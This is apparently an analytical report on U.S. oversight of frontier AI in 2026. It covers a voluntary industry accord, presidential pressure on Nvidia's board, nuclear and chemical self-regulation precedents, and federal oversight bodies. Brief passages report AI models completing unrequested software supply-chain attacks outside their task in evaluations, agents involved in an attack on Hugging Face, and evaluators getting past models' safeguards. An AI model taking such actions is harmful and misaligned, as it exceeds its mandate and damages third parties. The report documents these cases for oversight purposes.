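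Kumari considers the accord's lack of legal force its most important limitation. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, all of which the accord lacks. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out that competitors who meet to agree on standards may violate antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The meetings meant to supply the missing standard could therefore expose the signatories to lawsuits, a risk that a statute could remove but a voluntary accord cannot.

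Two months after the signing, the companies had agreed mainly on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, covers a meeting on 3 December between administration officials and the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI. According to the White House, by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls into effect. Minimum standards for those controls would be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The auditors would start work up to a month before there was a minimum standard to audit against. The White House did not name any auditor in its statement, as Reuters reported it.

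### Nvidia's board and the president

The board committee is the last safeguard in the accord. If a chief executive ignored an alarming audit, the most the committee could do would be to persuade the full board to dismiss him. In November 2026 the directors of Nvidia, a signatory and the leading maker of AI chips, came under heavy pressure over who should run the company.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November after reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. The board had reportedly been preparing to remove him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 17 November the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to a securities filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

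Trump took credit for persuading Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang. "I spoke to them," he told CNBC, according to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*. "And I convinced them." Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting. Trump said he had been represented there but did not confirm that he had joined. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* reports that the vice president and the commerce and treasury secretaries also helped persuade the directors. Nvidia acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government" but did not disclose what it was.

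Nvidia's board faced pressure from the stock market as well as the president. The company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left, and its shares rose by as much as 37% on the day it announced his return. *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*, a Bloomberg report by Boyle, Green and Trentmann, quotes Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, who blames both the falling share price and the president's support for Huang. The two are hard to separate, because Trump cited the fall in AI stocks as a reason to reinstate Huang. Trump also had a financial interest in Nvidia. His latest disclosure showed holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, which the White House says outside institutions manage without his input.

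The directors may also have changed their minds on the merits. Government officials assured them that Huang posed no security risk, and the board said it was satisfied with his candour. But the board voted before its own investigation into the intelligence operation had finished. John Coffee, a specialist in corporate governance at Columbia Law School, concluded that the board was being run "out of the hip pocket of the White House".

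The dispute is a useful guide to what an accord committee would face if it tried to delay a valuable product, although it did not concern a dangerous model and Trump was trying to save an executive, not to force a release. The share price might fall, and a president who regards AI as a race with China would have reason to intervene. The committee's independence would not help much. Under American stock-exchange rules, an independent director is one with no material ties to the company, which offers no protection against officeholders or investors. Directors are not protected from removal either. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace them. A person familiar with Nvidia's leadership told Bloomberg that its directors could be vulnerable if Huang decided to retaliate.

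Presidential pressure can also threaten an executive's job. In August 2025 Trump publicly called for Intel to dismiss its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over earlier investments in Chinese technology companies. Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct* describes how other executives, including Huang, vouched for Tan before Trump changed his mind. The government soon announced it was taking a 10% stake in Intel. A director who watched both episodes would have reason to ask what the president wanted before any important vote.

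Nvidia has since started looking for a chief compliance officer, and a new committee of independent directors now oversees national security and export controls. Five Democratic senators demanded to know why the president had intervened, and two congressional panels scheduled Huang to testify in early December. Congress can expose such pressure, but here it began asking questions only after the board had given way.

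### Do promises lead to laws?

Defenders of voluntary commitments often describe them as a first draft of regulation. Wildeford cites early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and federal rules later built on them. Companies can find out which practices work before legislators make them compulsory. Promises may also gain legal force without a new statute, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A practice that most developers adopt can therefore become the standard for judging the rest.

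Crowell & Moring find that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could supply the auditor qualifications that the accord lacks.

Congress's record suggests that voluntary promises can take the place of law. The 2023 signatories intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, but more than three years later Congress had not passed such a law. In 2026 Trump presented the accord while resisting calls for new safety rules, and the accord says only that it "may make sense" to codify the measures over time. The promises gave him something to offer instead of a law. Wang and colleagues had warned that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action even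 when a company changes nothing.

Delay is also more dangerous if the promises do not last. Wildeford recalls that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Aviation had decades to turn its customs into rules, but AI models can go from guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years.

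The November elections seem to have influenced the latest changes to the FRONTIER Act more than the accord did. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. According to Lau and colleagues, *Politico* reported that month that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not signed on. Legislators have taken ideas about what to require from the promises, but there is little sign that the promises have produced the votes to pass them. It is impossible to know whether Congress would have acted sooner without the promises.

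The verdict on the 2023 and Seoul promises is *failed*. They prompted some companies to publish frameworks, but signatories that missed a deadline or withheld a safety report faced no formal penalty. There is also no clear public case of a company giving up a product to keep a joint promise. The verdict on the White House accord is *untested* as of early December 2026, because its first deadline is 31 December.

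## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Companies find it harder to ignore a joint promise if an industry body inspects them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly plan to create such a body for AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each launched an industry-wide self-regulation programme after a disaster, with very different results.

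### How INPO inspects plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The standard history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews. The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all the utilities.

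INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like. They watch operators at work and review maintenance, training and radiation protection. INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those with poorly rated plants have to face their peers.

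The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation after a severe accident at any owner's reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

Only the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can order a plant to shut down; INPO cannot. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO normally deals with a utility in private, but that by 2000 it had twice passed its assessment to the NRC, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order.

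### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1988

INPO easily discovered that the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was badly run. It identified 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to TMIA, a campaign group. Some operators were reading unauthorised material on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, feared that poor radiation controls could let contamination spread beyond the site. He warned the head of Philadelphia Electric, the utility that ran the plant, that performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

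The company did not make that change. TMIA says management neglected the problem because it was preoccupied with building and starting up another nuclear plant, Limerick. INPO's warnings were also easy to ignore because it delivered them confidentially to the executives responsible for the problem, who could carry on as long as they could stand the embarrassment. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of detection, *p*, was high, but the loss that followed, *L*, was small.

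The NRC made the loss much larger. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant's two reactors to shut down because operators had slept on the job, played video games and fought with rubber bands and paper balls. Philadelphia Electric had to find replacement power and could not restart the reactors without the NRC's consent. The NRC also proposed a $1.25 million fine in 1988, but that was small compared with the cost of two years of lost output.

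When INPO returned in October 1987, after the shutdown, it found little evidence that anyone had held corporate managers accountable for conditions at the plant. According to TMIA, Pate called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation and blamed a major breakdown in management. In January 1988 INPO bypassed the executives and took its criticism to the board of directors. The company's president soon resigned and its chief executive retired early. The NRC let the first reactor restart in the spring of 1989.

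INPO's contribution to this is hard to judge, because the NRC had also found the company's performance unacceptable. INPO probably helped the directors see that retraining the operators would not be enough. But it had made similar criticisms before the shutdown, when ignoring them cost the company much less.

INPO therefore depends on a regulator whose firmness critics have questioned. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, found that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring anything of operators. Some of those decisions may have been sound, since an investigation can show that a risk is small. In 2025, President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, which makes the power behind INPO look less secure.

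INPO's membership is also under commercial pressure. Every nuclear operator used to join, but only one of nine nuclear start-ups has done so, according to an E&E News investigation described in Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said such companies question any spending that does not contribute directly to profit. He also said the NRC had delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO, so a start-up that stays out could escape some of that oversight.

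### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes of practice, and made it a condition of membership.

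The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust rules limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

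King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business, then scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

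Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

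*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, raises two further problems. Firms that struggle to cut pollution may be more likely to join the programme to get help, which would make it look worse than it is. The figures that King and Lenox used to track changes in output were also unreliable, because a factory whose output fell by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

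Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with the first problem by looking for reasons to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, but the pressure does not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The researchers could use such differences to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of firm that joins. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

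The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Average pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the difference equalled nearly four years of decline. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found an increase of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the estimated increase thus depends on the data and method, but neither the draft nor the published paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

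The record on accidents is better. Members' plants appear to have had about 0.7 to 3 fewer per 100 plants each year in the same period, depending on the estimate. Companies made better use of the programme's advice on accidents, perhaps because a company bears much of the loss from an explosion at its own factory, while its emissions mostly harm its neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, an industry body could do more to prevent failures that are expensive for them than to prevent harm to others.

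### Outside certification from 2005

The early programme had no independent audits, but in 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would check its members. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. Under the new rules, as described in a draft paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), accredited firms had to audit each member's headquarters and a sample of its facilities by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard did not specify how clean its factories had to be.

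The final paper, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. These results cannot rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that an auditor who checks procedures, in a programme that rarely punishes anyone, will not change much.

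The programme changed in 2002 partly because government rules by then covered most of its original activities. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that this share rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. The codes may have helped legislators decide what to require, but new rules after Bhopal were likely anyway.

### Which conditions mattered?

Penalties are the most plausible reason that self-regulation worked better in nuclear power than in chemicals. INPO's success is usually explained by its members' shared reputation, the threat of losing membership and insurance, and a regulator that could shut them down. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but it did not make them cut pollution faster. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its reputation by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem. Bringing in outside auditors had no measurable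 effect either. Peach Bottom supports the view that penalties mattered, since the company changed its leadership only after it had lost the use of its reactors.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders". Two industries are too few to prove this, and INPO also had fewer members than the chemical association, with regulation limiting competition among its members. INPO's success is also hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all the firms in such a concentrated industry join at once, which leaves almost no non-members for comparison. The NRC and the utilities also changed after Three Mile Island, so INPO's contribution can't be neatly separated from theirs.

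### How AI developers compare

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, much as Rees described the utilities. This is partly true, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But a developer can also gain from a rival's smaller failures, since customers can switch to its models more easily than households could switch nuclear utilities. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* opinion article, David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, doubts that any AI incident so far has been bad enough to inspire serious self-regulation.

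AI developers have little to fear from expulsion, because the body that might expel them does not yet exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA's penalties matter because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that AI start with a weaker arrangement, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of entering the American market. Until then, a developer that left would lose some prestige but could still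 sell its models, as could a company that left the White House accord.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and staff on loan from other utilities | Each company at first; outside auditors as well from 2005 | Technical experts under a majority-independent board |
| What they can see | Plants, records and operators at work | Management systems | Models that developers submit before release |
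| What they can stop | Nothing directly; the NRC can shut a plant | Nothing; the association can expel a member | Nothing at first; American releases if the law later requires a pass |
| Who can rewrite the rules | The industry, through INPO's board | The industry, through its trade association | Unsettled |

AI developers also face no equivalent of the NRC, a standing regulator that inspects a company, explains what is wrong and sets conditions for reopening. The federal government's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 was a sudden intervention, though TechCentral took it as proof that the government could switch off the most powerful models overnight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Victor thinks the government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene, and that this may be AI's biggest problem.

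Cooperation should be easier because a handful of American companies could cover most frontier development, but their rivalry makes it harder. Most nuclear utilities of the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing a lesson or lending an engineer. Victor expects few AI companies to lend key employees or risk exposing trade secrets, and suggests hiring permanent inspectors instead. Smaller developers also have reason to distrust a body run by the leading companies. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere has accused the leading companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as Taha reported in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*.

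AI models also change much faster than reactors. INPO can return to the same plant for decades and see whether it has fixed a fault. A Responsible Care certificate lasts three years, whereas OpenAI went from its first "High" cybersecurity rating to its first "critical" one in about seven months. An AI inspectorate on the chemical industry's timetable would approve a company's procedures and then miss several generations of models. Permanent evaluators inside the companies could keep up, but Victor thinks the ones Amodei has proposed are not independent enough.

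INPO *held* at Peach Bottom only if the NRC counts as part of the arrangement, because INPO's own warnings had not been enough. Responsible Care *failed* to make its members cut pollution faster than their competitors, though it may have helped them prevent accidents. The planned AI authority would start out closer to Responsible Care, because a developer could ignore the authority's findings and still release the model.

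## Federal oversight bodies under presidential control

INPO could rely on the NRC to close a badly run reactor. An AI inspectorate would need similar backing, and most of the U.S. bodies that might provide it belong to the executive branch, which the president heads.

A president can influence such a body in three ways. He can appoint and remove its leaders, which affects how safe they feel displeasing him. He also influences its budget and staff, and therefore how much it can examine. Congress votes the money, but presidents propose budgets and sometimes withhold funds. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit over it continued. A president can also change the body's mission, including what it looks for and whether it publishes its findings. A statute can limit each of these powers, but a body that exists only by executive decision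 has no such protection.

The table shows the legal position at the beginning of 2025.

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop | Limits on removing its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing centre at the Commerce Department | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing | None |
| Inspectors general | Their own department's records, and documents they subpoena from others | Nothing | The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons |
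| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony it demands from companies | Unfair or deceptive business practices | The president needs a cause listed in the statute |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Plants, records and staff | The operation of a reactor | The president needs a cause listed in the statute |
| Congress | Documents and testimony it subpoenas | Federal spending, and anything it can ban by law | The president has no power to remove members |

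### The testing centre at the Commerce Department

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from each company.

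In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still test models, but it would also help guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That September it published a highly critical evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It got its current name after a September 2026 order that, as Crowell & Moring explain, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

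The government hired a new director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also been acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

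In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The reason is not public. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

The centre still contributes to some public work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices it helped write in October 2026 for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. The same month, its partner Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tried it on about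 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. This research is useful, but Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and a partner's benchmark is a poor substitute for a government report on whether a particular model is safe.

### Thirty days to test a model

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was his administration's main attempt to organise testing before release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, reports that he nearly signed a version in May but withdrew it over concerns that it would block innovation. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, which the final order cut to 30 to address the industry's concerns.

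Under the order, a group of agencies runs a classified benchmarking process to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, but does not need a licence or clearance to release it. If testers discovered that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the order would give them no power to delay its release.

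The White House withheld its finished testing framework, and on 3 August it did not disclose what measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a model met the standard or whether the government treated two competitors alike.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that private review can help officials understand a risk, but accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The distinction is sound, although BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in recommending them.

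Shortly before the framework was finished, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether it was truly voluntary. The administration had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models ten days after signing the order, so a developer might well hesitate to refuse a request for access. The lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May suggest that taking part could reduce the risk of government disruption but wouldn't eliminate it. The possibility of such disruption gives the government more leverage than the order itself provides. But senior officials control that leverage, and they can use it or not for reasons unrelated to the test results.

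### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent and ministers' goodwill, but it has continued to publish unwelcome results. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. In September 2026 it published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

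The Institute published this 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The test also does not show how often the public version would behave this way, because that version has the safeguards. But customers and legislators learned something about the model that they might not have learned from OpenAI's own tests.

Money is one likely reason for the difference between the two institutes. Another is that most leading developers are American, so an adverse report usually does British ministers little harm. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception. The American centre's report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was similarly easy for the US government to accept. Neither government has shown that its institute could repeatedly criticise a company the government badly wanted to succeed.

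### The inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside a federal department and reports to both its head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could, for example, examine whether anyone had suppressed a CAISI finding. Inspectors general cannot order a department to change a decision, so their influence depends on access to records and freedom to report what they find.

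Presidents may dismiss inspectors general, but since 2022 the law has required them to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed, case-specific explanation. The delay gives legislators time to find out whether the president is trying to stop an investigation. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving this notice, citing changing priorities.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that their dismissals had been unlawful but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that if she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, so they had not shown the irreparable harm that would justify reinstatement.

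The ruling shows how a clear rule can fail to constrain a president. Trump dismissed the officials openly, so the chance of detecting the breach (*p* in the earlier arithmetic) was 100%, but the loss that followed (*L*) was close to zero. The notice was mainly meant to warn Congress before the officials left, and a ruling eight months later came too late to give that warning.

### Independent commissions and *Trump v. Slaughter*

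Congress designed the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, to be harder for a president to control. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A president who waited for terms to expire would fill, on average, about three of the five seats in four years. He could gain influence sooner by naming a new chair on his first day, since the old one customarily resigns.

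In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused them of no misconduct, writing that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The statutes for both agencies list three causes for removal, which are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office.

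Slaughter sued, and the lower courts followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal at will. The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to exercise it and can be responsible for their actions only if he can dismiss them. Roberts concluded that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will.

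The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The NRC's removal protection is unlikely to survive a challenge.

The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses the narrower ground that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. According to Talking Points Memo, Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority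 against Slaughter, wrote that the two decisions were in "serious tension".

The Court also left open whether Congress can restrict the president's power to dismiss judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, or leaders of bodies that exercise no executive power. An agency that could block a model's release would be enforcing the law against private companies, so under the Court's reasoning the president could dismiss its leaders. A body that only tested models and published the results might still qualify for protection, though the Court has not decided that. Congress therefore probably can't give a federal AI agency both the power to block releases and protection from dismissal, although that power is less secure without the protection. This limit does not apply to state regulators, because they do not exercise the president's power.

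Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree. If a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to act, those three would have to persuade at least one other member. But if the president dismissed both minority members and left their seats empty, the commission could not act. This deadlock would protect the public if a developer needed the commission's permission to release a model, but it would let the release go ahead if the commission had to issue an order to stop it.

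### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

The ruling changed who can control the FTC, but the agency kept its powers over companies. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face.

The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, so its inquiry is stronger than a request from CAISI. It can also sue a company that misleads customers. BBB National Programs cites the FTC's earlier cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims about AI products. A developer that advertised a safety practice it did not follow could face similar action, so the FTC might be able to indirectly enforce some voluntary promises.

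The inquiry is vulnerable because Trump can now dismiss the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, for pursuing or dropping it. A developer could also challenge the agency's authority. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* notes that the justices did not decide whether the FTC's other powers can survive without the removal protection. A developer might argue that Congress would never have granted those powers to an agency under the president's control.

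### Should the president control AI oversight?

The Court's first argument for presidential control is that voters can't dismiss an FTC commissioner but can blame a president who is clearly in charge. Roberts argued that divided control makes it easier to hide mistakes and avoid responsibility. He also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, because commissioners freed from the president's control may become more obedient to Congress.

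Control from one office can be faster, too. The administration both imposed and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, while an ordinary FTC investigation can take years. A single policy would also spare developers conflicting demands from the Commerce Department, the FTC and the Pentagon.

The argument from elections is weaker when voters cannot see what they are supposed to judge. They cannot hold Trump responsible for a lenient testing framework if he keeps it secret, or for dangerous models if CAISSI does not publish its findings. He also cannot run for another term. His party can still lose votes over his decisions, as it may have in November 2026, but voters choose a party for many reasons besides AI.

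An oversight body's independence is most valuable when the president and the companies want the same thing. Trump considers staying ahead of China and preserving the economic gains from AI more important than addressing public concerns, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), a CNN report. An official who wants to delay an important American model must therefore oppose both its developer and the president, who can dismiss that official.

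Central control also makes it more likely that several checks will fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing centre, a commission and an inspector general each have a 50% chance of exposing a danger. If they work independently, the chance that at least one does so is 87.5%. If a president silences all three half the time, it falls to about 44%. Adding more bodies under the same president may therefore achieve less than it seems.

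Independent commissioners can be slow, mistaken or too close to the industry, and a president elected to change their policy might have to wait years. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that Congress had created independent agencies for more than a century and that the historical evidence was too mixed to forbid them. She did not claim that they are always wiser. For AI, the better compromise may be to let the president direct policy while protecting the people who test models and publish the results. The president would still be responsible for stopping a release, but would find it harder to hide the reasons for doing so.

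### Congress after the November election

Congress is the only body in the table whose leaders the president cannot dismiss. Its committees can subpoena developers as well as officials, but the majority party normally decides when they do. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026, so they will control both chambers' committees from January 2027.

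Their plans include investigating how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Axios reported in September that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It intends to use its members' contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of AI incidents, but it has no subpoena power of its own.

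Subpoenas are likely to work better on companies than on the administration. A developer cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice secret, and it would risk its reputation by defying a committee. If an official refuses to testify, Congress can hold them in contempt, but the president's Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but that takes time. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after the Congress that subpoenaed him had ended.

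The budget gives Congress more immediate leverage. Congress could give CAISSI more money on condition that it publish its test results. Trump could veto the bill, and an override needs two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. However, either chamber can refuse to fund something the president wants until he accepts the condition. Such a bargain could protect CAISSI's work for a year or so, but Congress would have to negotiate it again in the next budget.

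The new majority has not yet decided who will lead the effort. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, did not rule out a special AI committee. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders opposed the idea because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Without a specialised committee, several committees may question the same executives about the latest scandal without any of them gaining the expertise to follow a model from testing to release.

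### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and, as of the announcement, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

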